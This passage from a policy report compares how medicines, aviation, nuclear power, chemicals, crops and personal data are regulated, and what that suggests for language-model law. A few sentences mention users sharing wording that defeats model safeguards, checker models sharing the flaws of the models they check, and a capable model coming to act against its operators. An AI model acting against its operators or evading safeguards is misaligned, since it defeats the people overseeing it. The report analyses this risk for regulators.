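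Even a trial of that size cannot detect very rare harms. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of an unusual blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. They found this risk because doctors had somewhere to report the clots and knew which patients had received the vaccine.

### How flying became safe, and what the certifiers missed

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the agency first agree on which safety rules apply. Engineers then use calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design complies. Every aircraft must match the approved design, and significant changes need new approval.

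A fault that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. Testing alone cannot establish that rate, because by the 3/*n* rule a company would need about three billion flight hours without a failure.

Engineers instead multiply the failure probabilities of redundant parts. If either of two parts can do a job and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, provided the failures are independent. The calculation is invalid if one cause can disable both parts.

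Accident investigation helps correct the mistakes that certification misses. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, recovers the flight recorders, reconstructs what happened and publishes its findings. International rules make prevention the only purpose of an investigation and leave blame to the courts. The FAA can then order every operator of that aircraft to fix the fault. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report near misses confidentially to a NASA system, with some protection against penalties.

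Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculates that airline passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, which makes flying about 39 times safer. Regulation explains only part of this improvement. Engines, radar and flight simulators also got better, and airlines had a commercial reason to prevent crashes because they lose customers after one. There is no large unregulated airline industry to compare with. But without public investigators and compulsory fixes, one airline's crash probably would not have led so reliably to repairs on its competitors' aircraft.

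The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the system can fail. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the compliance checking, partly because it could never employ enough specialists itself. It approved the MAX in 2017 as a modified version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967. The MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high, and that relied on one sensor at a time.

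Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as well short of catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. During development, Boeing increased the distance the software could move part of the tail in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials responsible for safety did not know. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

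A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had delegated too much. But the FAA's lack of information explains only part of the failure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

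Developers of language models also do most of their own safety testing. The aviation case suggests that regulators should directly check any changes a developer makes after the main safety assessment and any assumptions about what users will do when the system goes wrong. It does not show that delegation always fails, because accident rates fell for decades while the FAA delegated.

### Nuclear licensing and the price of a shutdown

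Regulators can estimate the risk of plane crashes by counting them, but severe reactor accidents are too rare for that. Their probability has to be calculated from the ways in which pumps, valves and power supplies might fail, and the results can be very imprecise. An American government study of 1975 put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year of operation. In a country with 100 reactors, that range is equivalent to an average of one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years.

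Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the collapse of reactor building in the United States, which critics of precaution often blame on strict licensing, began before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By September 1974, utilities had delayed 57 of their 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more, and 14 months later they had deferred 122. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected. These pressures affected nuclear plants more than coal plants because nuclear plants cost more to build.

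Licensing contributed to the costs. Regulators sometimes issued new rules when a plant was half built, so the owner had to redo work while paying interest on the loan. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for over half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet its reported construction costs fell for decades as it repeated similar designs.

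It's difficult to say exactly how much of the damage licensing caused, because a rule change hurts a badly managed project more than a well-managed one. The evidence suggests that unstable requirements and one-off designs did more damage than simply having to get a licence.

A regulator who considers only the worst accident may also overlook the risks of the alternatives. According to the OECD's *The PP and innovation*, debates about nuclear energy often focus on the possible consequences of an extreme accident rather than on average overall risk. Giving up a low-carbon energy source often means using one that emits more carbon and has its own dangers.

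The most direct attempt to measure such harm comes from Japan. After an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, all of Japan's reactors eventually stopped, and utilities burned more imported fossil fuel. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines whether higher electricity prices led to deaths in cold weather.

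Electricity prices rose most in the regions that had depended most on nuclear power, by as much as 38%. Neidell and colleagues used the regional differences to estimate how far people cut their electricity use, and then whether deaths in very cold weather rose more where prices had risen more. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. An earlier count had linked 1,232 deaths to the accident itself. Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

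High prices plausibly caused deaths by making homes colder, and the regional comparison rules out many other explanations because national events affected every region. But some people may have turned down their heating for reasons other than price, because officials asked people to save electricity after the earthquake and some regions were shorter of power than others. The estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and including them would make the shutdown look worse.

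The comparison with the accident is the weakest part. Most of those 1,232 deaths resulted from the evacuation, itself a precaution, rather than from radiation. No shutdown could prevent an accident that had already happened, so the proper comparison is with the accidents that might have happened if the other reactors had kept running. The abstract of a 2021 version of the paper makes a more modest claim and leaves out the comparison of death tolls.

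Even so, by a rough calculation from the same numbers, the shutdown would have had to prevent about one accident as deadly as Fukushima in under four years to save as many lives as it took. That seems unlikely, although an accident near Tokyo could have been far worse. The figures are therefore evidence against keeping the reactors off for years. They are much less informative about a stop of a few months to check whether other plants had the same weakness.

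### Which mistake has been commoner?

Evidence from drugs and electricity suggests that caution can cause large hidden harms. The best-known evidence on the other side is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection of case studies (2001 and 2013). The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the first volume's editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do.

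Asbestos is the clearest case of harm from late regulation. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain introduced dust controls for some asbestos factories in 1931, after doctors found lung disease in a large share of long-serving workers. It did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so people continued to die from exposures that had ended long before. Dutch researchers later estimated that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when its link with a rare cancer was plausible but unproved, instead of in 1993.

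This supports acting on early evidence more than acting before there is any, because Deane had seen sick workers and dust. A government following the weak form of the precautionary principle would have had good reason to control the dust long before 1931.

The case studies also cannot show how often regulators miss a harm, because the editors of the 2001 volume chose cases in which people had ignored a warning that proved correct. They invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap, and the 2013 volume includes a chapter in which Hansen and Tickner look for cases of unnecessary regulation. The chapter builds on the journal article *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

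Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave scientists "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

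| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists still disagreed or lacked evidence | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

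The other confirmed false alarms were swine flu, irradiated food, and a maize disease that American officials wrongly expected to ruin a second harvest. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms.

Their evidence does not support that comparison, because they counted alleged false alarms but did not count missed harms in the same way. The verdicts also depend heavily on how a false alarm is defined. They judged 32 alarms to be either real or false, and 4 of these (12.5%) were false. If all 32 unresolved risks turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. They accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

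A rule can also be far too strict without being a false alarm in this sense, as when a government spends a fortune to remove the last trace of a chemical that does slight but real harm. The list of 88 cases is also limited to dangers that somebody had argued about. No critic could name most of the drugs that companies might have developed without the 1962 law, so those losses could never appear on it.

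The review is more convincing as a check on anecdotes, because many of the critics' stories of excessive precaution turned out to involve real risks or no regulation at all. It also shows that precaution can cause direct harm. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly one of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

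The epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials feared that distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly debated the idea. Storing the vaccine could have let the government prepare for an epidemic without exposing 40 million people to a new risk.

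### Has Europe really been more cautious than the United States?

People debating AI law often assume that Europe regulates early and the United States waits for harm. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested this idea on a random sample of risks. The study became part of *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and three others.

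The researchers started with 403 published lists of risks, combined duplicates to get 2,878 separate risks, and drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly. They scored a year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. Scores in which the researchers had less confidence received less weight.

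The average difference in strictness between Europe and the United States was close to zero over the whole period. Neither side was ever stricter on 33 of the 100 risks, including 12 for which the researchers found no rules. Europe was stricter throughout on 11 risks and the United States on 9. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 and the United States on 14. The remaining 12 followed more complicated patterns. Between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, the average shifted towards greater European strictness by only 0.06, equivalent to 3 risks in 100 switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

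The political scientist David Vogel argued that Europe became stricter than the United States after about 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) say in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that Vogel relied too much on prominent cases. Europe did become more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, but the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, tobacco and terrorism.

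Random selection makes this study much better evidence about general patterns than a handful of famous disputes, but it is less informative about any single risk. The average gives equal weight to trivial and deadly risks, and to slight and huge differences in strictness. Treating missing information as a tie also moves the average towards zero. The researchers compared written rules, not enforcement. They did not assess which side was right, so the results cannot show whether false alarms or missed harms were more common.

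Writing precaution into the Maastricht Treaty did not make European rules noticeably stricter across the board, which is the most useful finding for the choice between kinds of AI law. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic chose where to be cautious, often in response to a crisis.

### Do language models meet the conditions that made these regimes work?

The successful parts of these regimes depended on several conditions. Language models meet some of them better than others:

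| | Medicines | Aviation | Nuclear power | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | A named illness and dose | Flight within set limits | Generating power at a licensed site | Only where a deployer sets one |
| Measurable outcomes | Recovery, death and side effects | Crashes and near misses | Faults and radiation leaks, but few severe accidents | Errors on set questions; effects on users' lives much less so |
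| Repeated trials | Trials on thousands of patients | Tests, then millions of flights a year | Tests of parts, never of a full disaster | Cheap and fast, but not always like real use |
| Reporting of failures | Compulsory for companies, patchy among doctors | Compulsory for accidents, confidential for near misses | Compulsory, with inspectors on site | Patchy, and developers see far more than outsiders |

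A symptom checker built on a language model could be tested much like a medicine. A clinic could offer it to a random half of its patients and compare how soon people with serious illnesses saw a doctor. Regulators could require such a trial before approval and reports of injuries afterwards. They couldn't do the same for a general chatbot, because there is no single group of patients to recruit or result to measure.

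In some respects language models are easier to regulate than drugs or aircraft. Testers can ask a model a million questions for much less than a clinical trial costs. A developer that hosts its model can release an update to a random sample of users and withdraw it the same day, whereas airlines had to ground Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months. The developer may also keep a record of conversations, which would tell it more about how people use its model than a drug company knows about how patients take its pills. But that record usually ends with the conversation, so the developer may never find out if a patient follows bad advice and dies at home a week later.

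The analogy with aviation fails here because a plane crash is obvious and investigators usually know where to look for the cause. When a chatbot contributes to a death, the family, the doctor and the developer may each know only part of what happened, and perhaps nobody will connect the parts. A law could require developers to report the failures they know about, but it could not make those failures as easy to notice as a crash.

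Multiplying probabilities is also much harder to justify for language models. Two copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so a prompt that causes an error in one will often cause an error in the copy that checks its work. Similarly, the backup generators at Fukushima were meant to cover for each other, but a single tsunami disabled nearly all of them. Users can also deliberately search for wording that defeats a model's safeguards and then share it, whereas gusts of wind are not aimed at a wing's weak points.

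A country that waits before approving a medical chatbot can learn from countries that don't, probably faster than Americans learned about thalidomide while Kelsey delayed its approval. Waiting gives much weaker protection against an agent that can attack computers anywhere, because a country that refuses to license the model can still be attacked by it.

Aviation also learned from accidents that killed hundreds of people at a time but left the industry and its investigators able to correct the fault. Regulators cannot plan to learn that way from a disaster that would kill millions. Nuclear licensing is the nearest precedent for dangers on that scale, and its risk estimates ranged a hundredfold even though engineers could trace how a reactor's pumps and power supplies might fail. Nobody can yet list the ways a highly capable model might come to act against its operators, so a regulator who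 demanded a numerical probability of that would mostly get the developer's judgement.

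## When does one general law work better than separate rules?

Medicines, airliners and reactors each have their own law, so their record shows what strict rules can do, but not whether one law for a whole technology works better than several narrow ones. Economists and legal scholars have theories about this, and governments have tried different kinds of law for chemicals, engineered crops and personal data. Some of those laws differ in both breadth and strictness, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the results.

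### When are lawsuits enough?

The most general law that applies to AI is much older than AI. Tort law, under which victims can sue for harm, covers a kick from a horse as well as bad advice from a chatbot. If the fear of lawsuits made companies careful enough, a legislature would need neither an AI statute nor special rules for each use. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

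1. **Who knows more about the risk.** A company that understands its product better than any regulator can choose the cheapest effective precautions, and the prospect of damages gives it a reason to take them.
2. **Whether the company could pay.** It cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harms larger than that.
3. **Whether victims would sue.** They often don't if the harm is spread thinly, appears late or has no obvious cause.
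4. **What each system costs to run.** Regulators have to check careful companies as well as careless ones, while courts act only after someone is hurt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $600,000 safeguard cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 1% to 0.1%. On average it prevents $900,000 of harm, so it is worth buying. But if victims would sue over only half the harm, the safeguard saves the company an average of $450,000 in damages, and the company does better without it. The same is true if every victim would sue but the company has only $50 million in assets.

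In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel applies the four factors to an imaginary lawyer, Jack, who asks ChatGPT to compare American and European law on buying stolen goods in good faith. The answer is wrong, Jack puts it in a court brief, and a client suffers. Sarel concludes that three of the factors tend to favour liability, because developers know more than regulators, the richer ones could pay for moderate harms, and regulating a cross-border service is expensive. The fourth favours regulation, because Jack directly caused the client's loss and OpenAI may owe the client no duty of care. The evidence may also disappear, since the model may have learned the right answer by the time of the trial.

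A score of three to one is not very informative, because a single factor can make lawsuits ineffective. In the safeguard example, the company won't buy the safeguard even if it knows far more than any regulator. A victim who wins in court against a foreign developer may also be unable to collect the money.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both regulation and liability is generally best, because regulators know too little about risk, and lawsuits give companies too weak an incentive to reduce it. If companies also fear lawsuits, regulators can set a lower minimum standard than they would otherwise need. Sarel warns that if obeying the regulator protects a company from being sued, a company that could cheaply do more will stop at the minimum.

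### When is a detailed rule worth writing?

Lawmakers also have to decide how much to settle in advance. Drivers know what a speed limit of 30 miles an hour requires before they set out, but they may learn exactly what "reasonable care" required only when a court decides. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

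A rule is a better investment the more often the same situation comes up. If a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard and saves $500 each time someone applies it, it breaks even after 2,000 uses. If new technology makes the rule obsolete within two years, it has to reach 2,000 uses before then to break even.

Millions of people talk to companion chatbots, so a rule about when a chatbot must disclose that it is artificial should soon be worth the effort of writing. Nobody yet has enough experience with agents that work for days on other companies' computers to write an equally precise rule for them. For now, a duty of reasonable care is probably the better choice for these agents, provided that someone could sue and collect damages.

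The more uses a statute covers, the fewer situations those uses have in common. The drafters then have to use vague standards or write separate rules for each use, which brings back much of the work a single statute was supposed to save. Scope alone doesn't determine how precise a law is, since a broad statute can contain precise rules and a law about a single product may require only reasonable care.

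### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that its subject made about as much sense as "the law of the horse". Courts hear cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but the general law of contracts and torts covers these cases. Someone who studied only the horse cases would miss the principles behind them. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) also expected lawyers' knowledge of computers to be out of date in five years, "if not five months". He therefore argued that lawmakers should clarify existing rights, create property rights where there are none, and let people bargain. Because lawmakers will often be wrong at first, he wanted them to choose rules that are easy to reverse.

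This is a good argument against special AI laws on fraud or defamation, which are wrong whatever tool somebody uses. But it relies heavily on bargaining, and Jack's client never had a chance to bargain with OpenAI.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied that the internet had changed facts on which older laws depended. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children is fairly easy to enforce in a shop. The ban was harder to enforce online in the 1990s because websites had no way to tell whether a visitor was a child. Shoppers would also notice an assistant who followed them around taking notes, but not a website that recorded what they did. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) describes law as one of four things that constrain behaviour, along with social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the physical world or, online, the software.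 Governments can change the software, so they need not treat online behaviour as beyond regulation.

Language models have changed another such fact. Until recently, anyone who could hold a fluent conversation was human, so no law had to require disclosure. Disclosure rules like Hawaii's replace information that people used to get automatically. The choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights is also architecture in Lessig's sense, because it determines whether anyone can later enforce an order to withdraw the model.

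*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* finds that generative AI breaks assumptions behind existing rules, which is closer to Lessig's view, but still recommends rules for particular uses, which is closer to Easterbrook's. Lessig's argument seems to justify new law only where an old law depended on something that is no longer true. With language models, it might no longer be true that people can tell who is speaking, find out whose work caused a harm, or recall a faulty product. These problems arise in nearly every use, so they suit a general law better than the question of how accurate a medical app should be.

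### Who pays when the cause is hard to trace?

Liability could itself be the main general law for AI. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, would replace most of the EU's advance duties on high-risk systems with liability, although they accept that society may still ban some systems outright. They divide responsibility according to how a system is deployed and where a problem with its data comes from:

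| Source of the data problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside conditions, such as new facts or missing data | Developer | Developer |
| Strategic behaviour, such as feeding the system false data | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of a system deployed once is a car-park camera that reads number plates. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer must update the camera. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator bears the loss. For a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and deployer would share liability for attacks on its data. They would also have a joint duty to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and the developer could not pass that duty on by contract.

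Banning such contracts would make a real difference. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) explains that, except for intellectual-property claims, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. Small companies that build on a model may therefore be left with losses they cannot pay. Joint liability would also spare victims from working out whether the developer or the deployer was at fault.

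A duty to correct mistakes works well when a chatbot keeps repeating a libel, but it comes too late for a patient who has died because of a chatbot's advice that chest pain was nothing to worry about. The family would also have to prove that the advice caused the death, usually by showing that this was more likely than not.

That standard of proof can free a company from all liability, even when statistics show that it has done great harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and that it raises the yearly rate of some injury from 10 to 13 per 100,000. The chatbot then causes 3,000 of the 13,000 injuries among its users each year. But each injured user can show only a 23% chance (3 in 13) that the chatbot was responsible, so in principle all of them would lose their cases. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability "scales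 automatically with the risk" and lets decisions wait until people know more. In this example, though, the company pays nothing until the chatbot has at least doubled the rate of injury. A regulator could act on the statistics without proving what caused any one person's injury.

Wolff (2026), in *Managing AI Risks*, makes a similar distinction between uses of AI. After a crash involving a self-driving car, someone usually reports it to an insurer, and it is clear whether AI was driving. Readers of false information online often cannot tell whether AI wrote it, and nobody can say precisely whom it harmed or how much. Liability and insurance therefore suit self-driving cars much better than disinformation.

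### Can insurance cover harm that nobody foresaw?

Howell would deal with unforeseeable harm from language models through insurance instead of rules based on risk management. In the interview with Pethokoukis, Howell suspects that rules that only the richest companies can afford to follow create "a de facto insurance fund", because those companies could pay if something went wrong.

Insurance can do more than compensate victims. Wolff notes that car insurers collected data on seat belts and airbags, and that fire insurers require smoke detectors or sprinklers. Insurers can update their conditions at each annual renewal, much faster than most legislatures can change the law. LawAI adds that insurers profit from research that makes their losses smaller or easier to predict, such as work on better headlights.

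But uncertainty is hard for insurers to price. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three outright and passed only one comfortably. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them. They can't rely on past losses either, because these range from a few hundred dollars over one chatbot's answer to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

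Wolff said in early April 2026 that most insurers had not excluded AI from their general policies and had paid few claims. CSIS later described insurers as retreating from AI coverage. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, and one insurer proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Both accounts could be right, because an insurer can get approval for an exclusion without using it. AIG says it has no current plans to use the one it requested.

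The largest losses are the hardest to insure. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer will pay out about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If they all use the same language model and one fault would hit every company at once, the average payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Few insurers would keep a reserve large enough for that one year. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and specialist AI policies typically cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

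Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. In the United States, reactor operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, and a 1957 law limits their liability. But that law covers only about a hundred reactors, all of which are also strictly regulated and need a licence from a federal agency.

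CSIS recommends a public database of AI incidents, licensed organisations that check companies' safety claims, and a government guarantee for catastrophic losses. These measures could make Howell's proposal workable for moderate harms. Insurance would then depend on reporting and testing, much as regulation does. But no payment could adequately compensate for a disaster that kills millions of people, and there might be nobody able to pay.

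### Chemicals: similar breadth, different burdens

The American and European laws on industrial chemicals are both general. Each covers tens of thousands of substances in many industries, with exceptions for products such as medicines that have their own laws. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 made the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gather the evidence against a chemical. The EU's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, requires companies to supply data on a chemical if they want to sell it. Congress strengthened TSCA in 2016.

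| | TSCA, 1976 | TSCA since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals already on sale | EPA needed grounds for concern before it could require tests | EPA must review them in order of priority and can order tests more easily | Companies must register them, with data, above one tonne a year |
| New chemicals | 90 days' notice, with no standard set of tests | EPA must reach a finding on risk before production starts | Same registration duty |
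| Restrictions | EPA had to show unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy | EPA must show unreasonable risk, without weighing cost at that stage | Authorities must show unacceptable risk, but companies need permission to use certain listed substances |

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the American market when the EPA began work under TSCA. Over roughly the next three decades, it required tests on only about 200 and restricted five. In its best-known failure, the EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, issued it in 1989, and lost most of it two years later when an appeals court ruled that the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Under REACH, companies had registered about 21,500 substances by the last main deadline in 2018.

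Much of the European data was poor. In 2018 German federal agencies reported that roughly a third of the files they checked on high-volume chemicals did not meet the legal requirements. REACH was also expensive. In 2003 the European Commission predicted direct costs of €2.3 billion over 11 years and possible health benefits of €50 billion over 30 years. The benefit estimate depended on an assumption about how much disease chemicals cause, and nobody has since measured the actual benefit well.

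The 2016 reform is useful evidence because it made TSCA stricter without making it much broader. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. But reviews of new chemicals slowed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA finished fewer than one in ten of these reviews within 90 days.

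These results come from the burden of proof and the regulator's resources, so they are evidence about a law's strictness rather than its breadth. American pesticide law is much narrower than TSCA, yet it requires pesticide makers to supply safety data before they sell a product. A general AI statute that made a regulator prove danger before it could ask for test results would probably fail as the 1976 law did.

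### Engineered crops: existing laws or a new one

In 1986 American officials decided that existing laws could deal with genetically engineered crops. The Department of Agriculture considers whether a plant could be a pest, the EPA regulates any pesticide the plant produces, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees food safety. The EU instead adopted a special law in 1990 that covers crops based on how breeders made them. Nobody may grow or sell an engineered crop there without approval, even if conventional breeding could have produced the same trait.

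More than 90% of American maize, soybeans and cotton is now genetically engineered. European farmers grow only one engineered crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the safety evidence and found no sign that the engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Long-term health trends in North America and western Europe showed no differences that would suggest a risk. But the review also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. Europe's caution about these crops looks like a false alarm, at least on food safety, although some of the evidence exists only because Americans ate them.

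Caution also meant that European farmers missed some of the benefits of engineered crops. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that these crops had, on average, increased yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers probably lost less than these averages suggest.

The American approach left gaps. In 1998 the EPA approved a maize called StarLink for animal feed but not for people, because its insecticidal protein might cause allergies. Grain merchants did not keep it separate from maize meant for people, and two years later testers found it in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products, though investigators never confirmed an allergic reaction. People could even more easily use a language model for a purpose it wasn't approved for. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture decided that it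 had no power over a herbicide-resistant lawn grass, because the developer had used no genetic material from a plant pest.

Europe's results came from the politics of growing engineered crops, not from having a special law for one technology. Under that law, the EU has approved dozens of engineered crops for import as food and animal feed but allowed almost none of them to be grown on its own farms. Canada's rules are broader than the EU's in one respect, because they cover any plant with a novel trait, including plants from conventional breeding. Canadian farmers still grow engineered rapeseed on a huge scale.

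The choice of trigger caused problems when gene editing arrived. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 1990 law's successor covered plants with small, precise edits but exempted plants made with older methods that cause random mutations. It took until December 2025 for negotiators for the European Parliament and member states to agree to exempt most plants whose edits could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Rules made under existing laws were also hard to update. The US Department of Agriculture exempted some edited plants in 2020, but a federal court struck down its rule in 2024.

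### Personal data: what did the GDPR change?

American privacy law grew case by case, sometimes in response to a single scandal. After a newspaper published a list of films the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented, Congress passed a law in 1988 to protect video-rental records. Other federal laws cover banks, children under 13, and doctors and health insurers. A patient's description of chest pain therefore has federal health-privacy protection in a hospital's files but usually not in a symptom checker the patient downloads. The Federal Trade Commission can still act if the app's maker breaks its privacy promises, and some states have partly filled the gap with general privacy laws.

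The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers personal data in nearly every business and public body. It requires both the hospital and the app to have a legal basis for using the patient's description and to protect it.

Economists have measured the GDPR's costs in several ways:

- **Apps:** Rebecca Janssen and co-authors (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones.
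- **Investment:** Jian Jia and co-authors compared young European technology companies with American ones. An early version of their study found 17.6% fewer investment deals in Europe after the GDPR took effect, and almost 40% less money in the average deal.
- **Competition:** Garrett Johnson and co-authors found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week. The market became 17% more concentrated, because websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018.

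The app result is the most striking but the least certain, because Google's store serves the whole world, so there was no unaffected store to compare it with, and Google was removing low-quality apps during the same period. The investment study has a better comparison group but covers only the short term.

The evidence that privacy improved is more mixed. Guy Aridor and co-authors found that a company collecting data from travel websites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR, though it could track the remaining ones for longer. Mert Demirer and co-authors found that two years after the GDPR, European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones. But Konrad Kollnig and co-authors found little change in tracking by outside companies across nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law. None of these studies measures how much harm people avoided.

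Europe had a general data-protection law long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. A 1995 directive already covered most industries and contained many of the same principles. The GDPR mainly tightened consent rules, extended the law's reach over foreign companies, and introduced fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Studies that compare the periods before and after 2018 therefore mostly measure the effect of stricter rules, although critics often use their figures against general laws.

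A narrow American rule had similar drawbacks when regulators enforced it strictly. In 2019 YouTube settled a case under the children's privacy law and agreed to stop personalised advertising on videos for children. Johnson and other co-authors found that the affected channels then made 13% fewer videos, and that viewing became more concentrated on the largest of them.

A general law's breadth still adds to its total burden, because a strict duty applies to harmless products as well as dangerous ones. Some of the apps that disappeared after 2018 may have posed no serious threat to privacy. But a general law also covers products that nobody thought to list, such as the symptom checker.

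A general law works best for duties that cost little to meet and make sense whatever a product is used for. For language models, these might include keeping records of each version, reporting serious failures and telling people that they are talking to a machine. An expensive duty such as a clinical trial belongs in a rule for medical uses, because a general law would impose it on homework tutors too.

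## How does the EU's AI statute treat language models, and how has it fared?

The European Union's AI Act bases most duties on what an AI system is for, to spare homework tutors from costly requirements. A program that marks exams faces strict rules, while a tutor that only explains homework mostly has to make clear that it is a machine. But the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and a language model has no single purpose. Legislators therefore added a separate chapter on general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024.

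### Four tiers and an extra chapter

The original part of the Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by their intended use:

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
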